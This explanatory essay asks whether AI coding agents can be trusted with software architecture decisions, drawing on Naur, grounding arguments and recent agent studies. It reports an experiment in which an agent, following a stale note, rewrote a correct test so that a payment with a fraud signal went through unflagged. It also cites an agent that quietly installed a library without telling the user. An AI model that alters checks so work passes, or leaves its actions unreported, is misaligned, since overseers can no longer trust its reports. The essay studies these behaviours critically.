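# Should AI tools be trusted to make software architecture decisions without expert understanding?

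## Architectural decisions and the tools that now make them

Software architecture is the part of a program's design that shapes the rest. It covers which components the system has, what each one does, how they exchange data, and which databases, frameworks and security arrangements they rely on. Until recently people made these choices, often developers without the title of architect. AI tools that write whole programs from a plain-language description now make many of them too, usually in the few minutes they take to write the code. Software engineers disagree about whether anyone should rely on the result when no expert has understood it. Some hold that the tools lack the understanding that design requires. Others reply that nobody has to understand generated code, because a team can check it by running it and easily replace it if it turns out badly.

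These tools use a language model, a deep-learning system that developers train to predict text, including program code. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue a half-written function. Developers then train it further on tasks such as following instructions and writing code that passes tests.

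A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, writing code and running it, and responds to the results. In *Agentic Programming*, Martin Fowler (2026) describes how a programmer types a request, often backed by saved guidelines, and the model creates and changes files, runs the program and checks the test results, sometimes for a long time, before a person evaluates the work. Older autocomplete tools proposed only a few lines for a programmer to accept or refuse. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla and Zhang (2026) illustrate the difference with an agent that, when asked to add a login system, may install an outside library for scrambling passwords and not mention it in its reply. The library brings licence terms and possible security holes, and the team may not learn of it until an audit.

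In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey, 37% of respondents used AI agents at work daily, up from 14% in 2025. Among architects, 52% did. The question covered agents for any kind of work, so the share who use them for code may be lower.

### What makes a decision architectural

A small online shop might have a payment component that charges customers' cards and a ledger component that keeps the accounts. Someone has to decide how a successful charge gets recorded in the ledger. The payment code could write a row directly into the ledger's database tables, call a function that the ledger provides and wait for a response, or put a message in a queue for the ledger to process later. All three options work on launch day, and customers would see no difference between them.

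A year later, the three ways of connecting the payment code to the ledger differ a great deal. If the payment code writes straight into the ledger's tables, and the refunds, gift cards and tax export do the same, nobody can rearrange the ledger without rewriting all four. If the payment code waits for the ledger to respond, the shop stops selling whenever the ledger is down. With a queue, the shop keeps selling, but the accounts run a little behind, and someone has to make sure a message that arrives twice isn't counted as two sales. How the two components may communicate is therefore an architectural decision. Whether the payment code keeps its list of declined cards in an array or a hash table is an implementation detail, because a programmer can change it in an afternoon without changing anything outside the component.

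Practitioners have found it hard to turn the contrast into a definition. In *Software Architecture Guide*, Fowler recounts an exchange with the computer scientist Ralph Johnson, who disliked defining architecture as the "fundamental organization" of a system because there is no objective way to say what is fundamental. He also disliked "decisions made early" and preferred the decisions you wish you could get right early. He ended with "Architecture is about the important stuff. Whatever that is". Fowler grants that this sounds trite, but he takes from it that an architect's skill lies in recognising which elements will cause serious trouble if nobody controls them.

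People want to get those things right early because they perceive them as hard to change, according to a passage from Fowler's column excerpted in *Fowler on Architecture* (Brodwall, 2003). Grady Booch, chief scientist for software engineering at IBM, writes in *Handbook of Software Architecture* that architecture consists of the significant design decisions, "where significant is measured by the cost of change". An architectural decision, then, is a choice about a system's structure that affects much of the rest of the system and is hard to reverse. Whether a choice qualifies depends on the system, since replacing a database is much harder for a bank than for a weekend project.

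Changelog's *Examples of architecturally significant decisions* gives a more concrete list from the programmer Michael Nygard, who counts a decision as architecturally significant if it affects the structure, the non-functional characteristics, the dependencies, the interfaces or the construction techniques. "Non-functional characteristics" is an older name for quality attributes, which are properties such as speed, security, availability or ease of change, as opposed to features. All three designs for the shop provide the same feature, recording a sale in the accounts, but they make different trade-offs between quality attributes. The queue improves availability, but the accounts are no longer up to the second. Whether that trade-off is good for this shop depends on how the owner uses the accounts, which can't be determined by inspecting the code.

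Anton Jansen and Jan Bosch proposed in 2005 that an architecture is a set of design decisions, whereas most earlier definitions described components and connectors. They worried that knowledge about these decisions would be lost. For example, code may show that payments go through a queue, but not that the team first tried direct calls and abandoned them after an outage. If nobody has recorded the reason, the next developer may undo the decision. The common remedy is a decision record, a short document that states an architectural decision, the reasons for it and the options rejected. Nygard coined the term "architecture decision record" in 2011. In *Architecture Decision Record*, Fowler (2026) advises keeping each record to about a page, storing it with the code and never rewriting it. When the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and links the old one to it. He adds that writing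 the record may be more valuable than the document itself, because it brings out disagreements that a group would otherwise leave unspoken.

Johnson also suggests that architecture is the shared understanding that a project's expert developers have of its design. Taken literally, this definition would mean that a system no expert has understood has no architecture. Booch's usage, in which every software system has an architecture, is more practical here. In most cases, he says, the architecture emerges without anyone having intended it as a whole. The shop's payment code, for example, will reach the ledger in some way, whether a person or an AI tool decided how.

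### How the tools come to decide

Developers consulted language models about design before the tools could act on their own advice. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 291 design conversations that developers held with ChatGPT between May 2023 and January 2025 and shared on GitHub. The developers mostly wanted knowledge or design-related code, and the median conversation ran to five rounds. In these conversations, a person reads the suggestion and decides whether to act on it, but a coding agent can carry out its own suggestion without that step.

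*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed six coding tools and identified five mechanisms by which a tool makes architectural decisions that nobody asked it to make.

- **Model selection.** Different language models structure code differently for the same request, so a developer who picks another model from a menu may get a differently built system.
- **Task decomposition.** Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, hands subtasks to sub-agents that work on separate files. If one of them gets payments and another the ledger, the boundary between the components falls where the agent happened to divide the work.
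- **Default configuration.** A team can put a rule in an instruction file, for instance that only the ledger may touch the ledger's tables. Without such a rule the agent falls back on whatever its training data made most likely.
- **Scaffolding and autonomous generation.** A starter template already fixes the framework, the database, the login system and the hosting. An agent that builds a complete project from one prompt fixes all of these at once and shows no reasons.
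- **Integration protocols.** Some tools connect a system to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol; older ones write the connections into the code and so tie the system to the platform that generated it. Either way the tool chooses the arrangement, and the team inherits it.

The model itself produces the structure only in task decomposition, defaults and autonomous generation. A person selects the model, and a person probably wrote the template, though neither may have thought of it as designing somebody's shop.

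To show how much can depend on a prompt, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build three versions of a customer-service chatbot, each from its own prompt and with no shared context. All three used the same web framework and the same small language model.

| What the prompt asked for | Files | Lines of code | What the agent built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of frequent questions | 2 | 141 | A loader for the list and a chat handler |
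| Return answers as structured data in a fixed format, with validation | 4 | 472 | A format checker, automatic retries and a fallback reply |
| Act as an agent that can search a knowledge base, look up an account and pass the customer to a human | 6 | 827 | A registry of tools, a loop that calls them and a database |

Konrad and colleagues offer this comparison as "illustration, not experimental proof", and base the five mechanisms on the survey of tools instead. They ran each prompt once, with one agent. They call the three systems versions of the same task, but a chatbot that can look up an account does more than one that recites answers, and a human programmer would also have needed more code to build it. The comparison still supports a narrower point, which is that the finished third system included a database although its prompt, as they summarise it, named three abilities and no database.

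The later study *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) measures the effect by comparing four sets of instructions on eleven structural metrics. How much the instructions affected the structure depended on the architecture being changed, so no single figure describes how strongly a prompt shapes a design.

There is more evidence on prompts that leave the choice open. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code 100 questions, such as "i need a database, what should i use", across four starter projects and three models. None of the questions named a product. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained an identifiable choice. Stripe accounted for 64 of the 70 payment choices, and PostgreSQL for 73 of the 125 database choices. In 12% of cases, the agent wrote its own code where it could have used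 an existing product. Ong and Vikati say they cannot tell whether a frequent choice is better or just more common in the training data.

Their company repeated the exercise with a newer model in mid-2026. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the share of home-made code rose to 21.4% of 761 choices. The oldest model in the comparison had never written its own solution for caching, which means keeping copies of data that the program needs often, but Claude Fable 5 did so in 16 of 28 cases. A team that changed only the model could therefore have got a different design from the same two-word request. Amplifying sells benchmarks to the makers of developer tools and has an interest in making agents look like important buyers, but the counts are simple.

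In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad and colleagues say that agents' decisions differ from human ones because agents make many choices at once, within seconds, and leave no record of their reasons. Yet reasons do sometimes appear in Ong and Vikati's 2,430 responses. All 16 of the home-made caches came with a written note that named Redis, a standard product, as the replacement for when the system grew. In 136 responses, the agent asked a clarifying question instead of choosing, for example about the expected volume of work. But the reasons are not always about the project. In one case, the agent built its own login system because the hosted alternative required an account that only a human could open.

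How much of this a person sees depends on how they work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in 2025 for building software by describing it to a model, without reading the resulting code. Fowler distinguishes this from what he calls agentic programming, in which people also let the model write the code but still care about it and often review it in detail. Konrad and colleagues add "vibe architecting", where prompts shape the architecture and nobody deliberately designs it. Even a careful agentic programmer can do this, for example by checking that every line of the payment code is correct without asking whether that code should write to the ledger's tables at all.

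Many developers keep some control over the larger choices. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Only 34% gave the agent high autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any of eleven activities, and 54% said they step in when an agent takes a wrong or overcomplicated approach. But respondents who gave agents more freedom in planning, architecture and security work also approved the agents' actions without close review more often, for all seven kinds of action in the survey. The data are self-reported by volunteers and show only a correlation, but they suggest that people who delegate the big decisions don't compensate by reviewing the agent's actions more closely.

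### The argument against trusting them

"Without expert understanding" has two readings. It can mean that the model lacks the understanding, or that the person using the model lacks it, and these call for different remedies. If an experienced payments engineer uses a poor model, the engineer can look at the proposal to write into the ledger's tables and refuse it. If a shop owner who has never programmed uses a model that really does understand design, the owner is in roughly the position of someone who hires a good architect. The sceptic's case concerns the combination in which neither has it. It runs as follows:

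1. Sound design decisions need an understanding of the requirements, the algorithms and the architecture.
2. Language models lack this understanding.
3. A user without expertise can neither supply it nor notice its absence.
4. So nobody should trust the design decisions that a model makes for such a user.

A requirement here is something the software must do or be, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, the shop's accounts must agree with the bank at the end of the month, even if the owner never mentioned it. An algorithm is a step-by-step method, such as one for matching card charges to lines on the bank statement.

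Some people reject premise 1 and would instead check generated code by its behaviour, replacing it when it fails. They hold that a decision is sound if the resulting system does what it should, and that tests can establish this without anybody understanding the design. Some teams already work this way in software factories, where agents write and check the code and no person reviews it. People who hold this view also question whether such decisions are still architectural. If an agent can rebuild the shop's payment component overnight, the choice between a queue and a direct call may no longer be hard to reverse, and by Booch's test it would then no longer be an architectural decision.

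*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes a more moderate position. It argues that coding agents can replace human inspection of individual changes, and answers the objection about architecture by moving that judgement into design documents, decision records and dedicated architecture reviews. It also argues that reviewers of individual changes mostly catch surface defects and style problems. This position is consistent with premise 1 and disputes only where in the process the understanding is needed.

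People who think models understand programs, or understand them well enough for the purpose, dispute premise 2. They can still accept everything the sceptic says about what design requires.

One objection to premise 3 is that a non-expert can contribute more than the sceptic allows. The shop owner knows better than any engineer how the shop uses its accounts, and an agent can draw this out by asking the right question. Written guidance can also supply expertise the owner lacks. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's code kept closer to the intended design once the model had an architecture document to work from, and adds that such guidance helps only if it is correct. An agent's good questions do not settle the second half of premise 3, which concerns whether the owner could tell a correct document from an incorrect one.

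Someone could also accept all three premises but not the conclusion, because trust comes in degrees. A person might reasonably let a tool choose the database for a hobby project but not let it make any decisions about a payroll system.

The argument also requires "understanding" to mean the same thing in premises 1 and 2. The computer scientist Peter Naur held that programmers need a "theory" of their program, the knowledge that lets them explain it, justify its design and change it well. Others might use "understanding" to mean only the ability to say correctly what a piece of code does. A sceptic who means Naur's theory in premise 1 must also show, for premise 2, that models fall short of it. An example of a model misreading a function is not enough to show that.

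## What it means to understand a program

Many people who doubt that language models can design software rely on Naur's essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

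### Naur's notion of a theory

A theory in Ryle's sense is something a person has, not a set of statements on paper. Someone who fishes well or makes good jokes behaves intelligently and can notice and correct mistakes, but may be unable to say how. A person with a theory can also explain what they do, justify it and answer questions about it. Ryle did not think that intelligence consists in following rules. People can follow a rule well or badly, so they would need further rules for how to follow it, and so on without end.

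Naur illustrates this with physics. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, a physicist must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise new cases that resemble them. Naur thought nobody could state the criteria for such resemblances, any more than for resemblances between faces or tunes, and concluded that no set of rules could express a theory.

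A programmer's theory concerns how a program handles some part of the world. Naur lists three abilities that come with it and that go beyond anything in the documentation. In the online shop with its payment and ledger components, they would look like this:

- The programmer can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and the reverse. They know, for example, that the message queue is there for the times when the ledger is down.
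- The programmer can justify each part of the program. They may appeal to a design rule or an estimate, but somebody has to judge that the rule fits the case, and Naur says this judgement rests on the programmer's direct knowledge.
- The programmer can respond well to a request for change, because they see which existing facility the new demand resembles. If the shop wants to sell gift cards, they see that a gift card is money the shop owes a customer, and that the refund code already handles such debts.

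Naur's main evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. A team he calls group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and arranged to receive the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several of the major plans it submitted for review, group B ignored facilities that were already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

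With that help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without group A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but many kinds of additions had made it useless. Naur also describes a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who had worked on it since its design could diagnose faults from the annotated code and their own knowledge, while customers' programmers, who had full documentation, regularly got stuck. Both cases are anecdotes without a comparison group. Naur says that similar problems arise in teams that change gradually, so some of the compiler's deterioration might have happened even with group A in charge.

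Naur concludes that a program is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, although it may go on producing useful results. People notice only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive the program, a new team would have to rebuild the theory, which Naur considers "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. A newcomer has to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher. If no such people remain, he would usually have the new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

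### Code, documents and working changes

Having the theory is more than knowing the source code. *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs* describes an experiment in which developers of varying experience read the same code. After 38 minutes, one of the less experienced developers said that it computed a line number and fired an event, but missed that it also changes stored data. Another took 51 minutes and described each step, including the change to the stored data. An experienced developer took a minute and said it was "just updating a cache". The paper also lists questions about code that developers had reported as hard to answer. The largest group, with 42 reports, concerns reasons, such as why somebody built something one way and not another. The outage behind the shop's message queue is one such reason.

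Documentation can record the outage, but group B had documentation and still went wrong. *Holding A Theory* (codepoetics) argues that group B had all the information but didn't know which parts mattered. On this reading, some of a program's theory is in the code, the documents and the organisation, not entirely in people's heads as Naur claims, and better documentation could have led group B to the right facilities. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) is likewise based on the view that well-written prose can convey a program's theory. But teams seldom write such prose. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that a project's shared understanding is rarely in one place. Programmers used to maintain part of it because they had to question each other before changing each other's code, and coding agents remove much of that need.

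Making working changes is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all give the required behaviour. Some extend the existing design, while others patch it. For example, a patch that records gift card sales by writing directly to the ledger's tables may pass every test of the shop's behaviour.

*Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) found a similar gap. Six coding agents were nearly perfect at most kinds of large, artificial editing task, often because they wrote small scripts to search or rewrite the code. The researchers then gave them two classes (bundles of related code) that computed the same things in differently written lines, apart from a few real differences, and asked them to move everything the classes shared into a common parent.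 As the classes grew longer, accuracy fell sharply. The agents still preserved the program's behaviour in over 90% of cases. They mostly failed to improve its structure as asked, leaving shared code duplicated because they hadn't located the real differences.

### Can a model have a theory?

In *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, Dave (2025) uses Naur to argue that language models can't replace human programmers. He says that programming requires a theory in Ryle's sense, and that a model cannot have one. He gives three reasons: people develop theories only by doing the work, models take in only the output of work, and a model's apparent ability to explain a program is an illusion.

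The claim about doing the work comes from Ryle, who thought that building a theory differs from going over an existing one as a farmer's work of digging and laying gravel for a path differs from strolling along it afterwards. Dave infers that reading finished code can't give the reader the mind that produced it. In the Hacker News discussion *Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and LLMs replacing human programmers*, a commenter called n4r9 objects that this describes how humans come by theories, and asks why there couldn't be another way. Ryle's comparison also allows more than Dave infers from it, because someone who works out how an unfamiliar program behaves by forming guesses and testing them is making a path of their own. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reads Ryle this way in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, and thinks Ryle is more open than Naur to the idea that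 people can learn a system from its code.

In the first stage of training, a model takes in only the output of work, because it learns by predicting existing text. A coding agent also runs programs and reacts to the results. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) analysed 29,260 recorded sessions of the agents he used between February and October 2026. About a quarter of the lines of code they wrote were in programs that they ran once, to find something out, and never saved. In the subset of sessions where he could link saved code to earlier results, 27.9% of the saved lines belonged to edits containing a name or number that had first appeared in a program's output. Monperrus treats this as a minimum, since an agent can learn from a result without copying anything from it. The figure could also be too high, because one copied name is enough to count every line of a long edit. The sessions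 all come from one researcher's projects. Much of what agents find out this way is narrow, such as the format of an outside service's replies, but the agents were still doing some of the work themselves.

n4r9 asks why the claim of illusion doesn't apply equally to people. Naur defines a theory by what its owner can do, and observers can judge a colleague's theory only by the explanations and changes the colleague produces. If a model reliably produced the same explanations and changes, calling its understanding an illusion would require a further test that humans pass and the model fails. Naur wrote that the theory is "inextricably bound to human beings", so he would probably have agreed with Dave. But his argument is that no written rules could capture the resemblances involved, and a trained network doesn't need anyone to write such rules. Networks now recognise faces, one of Naur's examples,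 although nobody has stated the criteria.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded the internal numbers of two medium-sized models while they worked as coding agents, and trained a simple classifier to predict from those numbers whether the current version of the program would pass its tests. At its best, the classifier ranked a passing version above a failing one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted the results of later edits better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead, though part of that may reflect how easy the task was rather than foresight about particular edits. So the models carry some information about whether the program works, which goes beyond producing plausible text but is much less than understanding why the program is designed the way it is.

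A more modest version of Dave's suspicion has some support. When Balepur and colleagues stopped renaming the variables in one of the two classes, the agents' accuracy rose more than when any other kind of disguise was removed. The agents apparently relied partly on names when they should have compared what the code does. This shows shallow understanding in a particular task, which better models might overcome, not that models can't understand programs. Some philosophers have more general reasons to think models can't understand, which concern grounding, the connection between symbols and what they are about.

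### Goedecke's reply

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke accepts Naur's view that the main product of engineering is a theory of the program, but argues that agents build theories too. Their logs are full of guesses about how a system works, attempts to confirm them, and revised guesses. He sometimes races agents to find a bug, and sometimes they win. He doesn't believe that anything could debug a million-line program without building a theory of it, and he doesn't much care whether that theory is "real" or a synthetic equivalent. He is more cautious about treating working changes as evidence of a theory, because he says they might come from matching patterns in the training data, or from local theories that fail when too many are combined.

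He also concedes that engineers who use agents understand their own systems less well, but argues that every mental model leaves things out. Programmers who knew every line of their own code still relied on libraries and operating systems whose workings they had never studied. This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete understanding, but it doesn't show that all omissions are equally harmless. The shop's engineer can ignore how the operating system schedules its processes, but needs to know whether a message that arrives twice counts as two sales.

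His account of his own work shows how much he still depends on his own theory. He starts two or three agents at once and compares their output with his mental model of the system. About 80% of the time it doesn't fit, and he stops the agent or corrects it. He reviews the other 20% carefully, and about half of that, or roughly 10% of the total, ends up in a change he submits. These figures are one engineer's estimates of his own habits, and they aren't an error rate, because he also uses agents to explore questions. But he can reject the 80% only because he has a mental model to compare it with. A shop owner who has never programmed would see that the code runs but would have no such model.

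Goedecke thinks the serious limit is that agents don't retain what they have worked out. They start each session like Naur's new team with no one left to ask. Some models struggle to retain it even within a session. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) had agents explore small generated programs and write down, every three actions, which parts depended on which. Gemini 2.5 Pro built a reasonable map by the ninth action and then lost 12 correct connections in a single update, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never lost one. Sapunov calls the results preliminary, as each model explored only three programs, once each, and newer models may well do better.

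### A system whose authors have all left

Naur's advice to discard such a system is hard to follow in practice. Goedecke says he has taken over abandoned programs by first understanding one path through the program from end to end, then branching out with careful changes. He adds that nobody can rewrite a very large system from scratch, because it contains thousands of odd cases that its users depend on. Successful rewrites replace one piece at a time, so the team has to be able to change the old system anyway. The programs Naur had in mind were also much smaller. By Goedecke's figures, the compiler GCC grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to over 14 million in 2015. In a system of that size, everyone works with a theory that is partly wrong.

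Jani Hartikainen replies in CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) that Goedecke has built a new theory rather than recovered the old one. Naur's text supports him. Naur rules out revival "merely from the documentation", but allows that a team might revive a program at a high cost and end up with a theory that differs from the original. On this reading, the two sides agree about what people can do, and their dispute is over terminology.

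The difference matters when the original team had a reason that it never recorded. A new team at the shop could find its own good reasons for keeping the queue. But if the old team had avoided a certain payment provider because of a legal dispute, the new team couldn't discover this by studying the code, however skilled it was. An agent would be in the same position. Human successors manage the inherited system without having done the original work, which weakens the argument that only those who did that work can understand a program. But a more capable model still couldn't recover unrecorded reasons from the code. Human successors can at least ask the owner or a former colleague, and remember the answer later.

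### An agent that keeps notes

Goedecke's point about retention applies to some tools more than others. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists five coding agents for everyday use, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, that keep some form of memory between sessions. It also lists five, mostly for research and benchmarks, that treat each task as new.

Notes can supply a missing fact. In one experiment in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a program contained two interchangeable login components, and nothing in the code indicated that the team had approved only one of them. Without notes from an earlier session, a strong and a weak model both chose the wrong component in all five attempts. With the notes, both always chose the right one. The test is tiny, but the result is unsurprising, because the models could not have worked out the team's decision by reasoning alone.

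A model could instead work with a very long context (the text it can take into account at once). Models in the same study could pick out the current version of a payment format from among outdated ones in as much as 280,000 tokens (fragments of text), so finding a fact in a long context was not the difficulty there. However, *Stratum* (Sehgal, 2026) reports that mid-size projects already exceed the largest contexts in commercial use. It also found that, in 752 real bug fixes, 47% of the pairs of files that developers had changed together had no structural connection in the code. An agent needs the project's history as well as its current text to know that such files belong together.

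In experiments on realistic tasks, such history helped modestly. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had an agent solve a project's earlier tasks in order while a memory system took notes, then gave it a later task from the same project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, its success rate rose from 35.3% to at most 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, memory made it slightly worse on average when the history included unrelated work. In 115 failures that the researchers traced to the notes, the agent tended to follow an old solution without checking whether it suited the new problem. Full records of the earlier sessions, including failed attempts, let it finish in about 34% fewer steps than without memory, but didn't raise its success rate more than the best notes did.

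*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests the value of past experience separately from the difficulty of selecting it. Each of its 111 tasks comes with a piece of experience that had already helped one model. When five other models were given this experience directly, the success rates of four rose by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. When memory systems had to find useful experience themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than the model without memory. This resembles codepoetics's explanation of group B's failure, in which the useful material was available but hard to select.

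Notes can also do harm when they preserve a conclusion without the reasons for it. In an experiment from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent spent ten sessions fixing outdated tests and saved a note that the remedy is to change the test to match the code. It then faced a case where the test was right and the code was wrong. The code was supposed to flag a payment for review if there was any sign of fraud, and a restriction prevented the agent from correcting the code. In all twelve runs with such a note, the agent rewrote the test so that a payment with one sign of fraud would go through unflagged.

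People's notes cause similar trouble. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a check of 356 public projects, 23% of which had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. It also cites a case in which agents followed an outdated rule to store money as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most fractions of a dollar exactly, even though the existing code correctly used whole cents. The proposed remedy is another instruction, which tells agents to follow the code's conventions wherever the documentation disagrees with them. That would work in the money case, but following the code would have been wrong in the fraud case. Ryle's objection to rules applies here, since someone still has to recognise which kind of case this is. The agents in the fraud experiment could do that when they had no note to follow, and they left the correct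 test alone in all twelve of those runs.

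## Whether language models can understand code

A shopkeeper connects the word "refund" with money that goes back to a customer, whereas a dictionary only defines it using other words. Some researchers doubt that a system can learn the shopkeeper's kind of connection, called grounding, from text. If they are right, a language model could write working refund code for the shop without understanding it.

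### The grounding objection

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because they can draw on that language and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way. He argues that any meaning in a system that only manipulates symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

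His remedy is to tie the basic symbols to categories, such as horses, that the system learns to recognise through its senses, and to build other symbols out of these. He was criticising AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and thought they might be the mechanism that learns the categories. Language models are neural networks, so his criticism doesn't apply to them directly. The dictionary example still applies, because a network that learns only from text also receives nothing but symbols.

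Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this worry to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. In their best-known example, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how one of them replies to the other, and eventually it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" even though it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help.

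Bender and Koller were writing about models such as BERT and GPT-2. They sent GPT-2 a similar plea for help with a bear, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give far better answers, but people still disagree about whether that refutes the argument. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) offers university teachers materials on the counterarguments and reports that the debate captivates many students.

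For code, Bender and Koller use a more exact definition. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They then imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. If someone asked this model to execute a program, it would fail, because nothing in its training data indicated what the commands do. They admit that the test is unfair, and say that this is their point. Applied to coding tools, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

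1. Understanding code means knowing how its text relates to something outside the text.
2. A system can't learn this relation from the text alone.
3. Language models learn from text alone.
4. So language models don't understand code.

Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn something about the meaning of Java from real code on GitHub, because that code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should output for a given input. If its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret these tests, the model would have "partial grounding". The thought experiment therefore applies to code with the tests removed, and developers don't train their models on that.

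### What changes when the system can run its code

Coding agents learn from more than text. Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), learned from records of more than 120 million Python functions running, including the values of local variables after each line. It also learned from three million sessions in which an agent edited code and ran commands in real software projects. Later in training, it received a reward when its changes passed hidden tests. Agents also get feedback while they work, as in the sessions Monperrus recorded.

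On Bender and Koller's definition, the meaning of a program is how it turns inputs into outputs. Those outputs are often symbols themselves, so these results can show a model what a program means even though they reach it as text. When a program prints a number, the model sees the output it needed to find out, whereas a dictionary entry only describes a horse. The objection that the model is still moving from symbols to other symbols is stronger when the symbols refer to things outside the computer. An agent can see that the ledger has a new row, but somebody still has to connect the row with money in a bank account.

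So it matters what the code is supposed to be grounded in. One candidate is its execution, which coding agents can access directly.

Agents have much less to go on when a decision depends on the machines the code will run on and the load they will carry. The records Meta used left out global variables and external side effects, such as changes to a database. For solutions to programming contests, Meta also discarded records of more than 10,000 steps. Later training rewarded contest solutions only if they stayed within time and memory limits, so the model could learn something about speed. But a contest program that runs by itself for a few seconds is very different from a shop's system that handles thousands of customers paying at once. A team can narrow this gap by letting the agent run load tests and read the live system's logs. Without them, an agent choosing between a queue and a direct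 call has to rely on what other people have written about queues.

The meaning of code can also come from the purposes of the people it serves. Bender and Koller say that a system can learn meaning only as far as its data represent what people intend. A coding agent sees some of those intentions in requests, bug reports and tests. By running a shop's code, it can discover that the accounts are two minutes behind, but not whether the owner considers the delay a problem.

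Even a visible result is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it should have been. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django. Web software sometimes requests only a page's headers, which describe the page, and the task was to make Django leave out the page's contents in such cases. A Gemini model's patch did so, but left a header that may have wrongly given the length of the contents as zero. The human programmer's patch also removed that header. The model could have found the header by running the code, but recognising it as a mistake required knowledge of the relevant web standard, which the prompt didn't fully explain.

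The premise that models learn from text alone is therefore false for how code executes. It is closer to the truth for how a system behaves under load and what people want from it, which an agent mostly knows about from other people's descriptions.

### What researchers find inside the models

The premise that a system can't learn meaning from text is harder to test, because researchers have to know exactly what was in the training data. Jin and Rinard solved this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) by training a model from scratch. It had 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and learned from 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language. Each program steers a robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turn right". Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the five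 grids that the program produced from them, but never where the robot was in between. The model was trained only to predict the next fragment of text. By the end of training, it could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal numbers, as Silva and colleagues later did with coding agents. The probes' task was to predict, as the model wrote a program, the robot's current position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The best probe scored 82.3% on a combined measure of the three.

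The probe itself might have calculated the robot's position from a list of the commands so far, if that was all the model's internal numbers contained. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They recalculated the robot's movements and trained new probes on the same internal numbers. A bare list would have been just as useful under the new meanings, but the strongest probe's score fell to 76.1%, and a simpler probe's fell from 79.1% to 66.7%. The model's internal numbers therefore contained some information about what the commands actually did.

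The programs had no loops or conditions, and each came with examples of its effects, so the model had the partial grounding that Bender and Koller allow for. They had said that a model would also need to be equipped to interpret such examples, but this one learned to use them just by predicting text.

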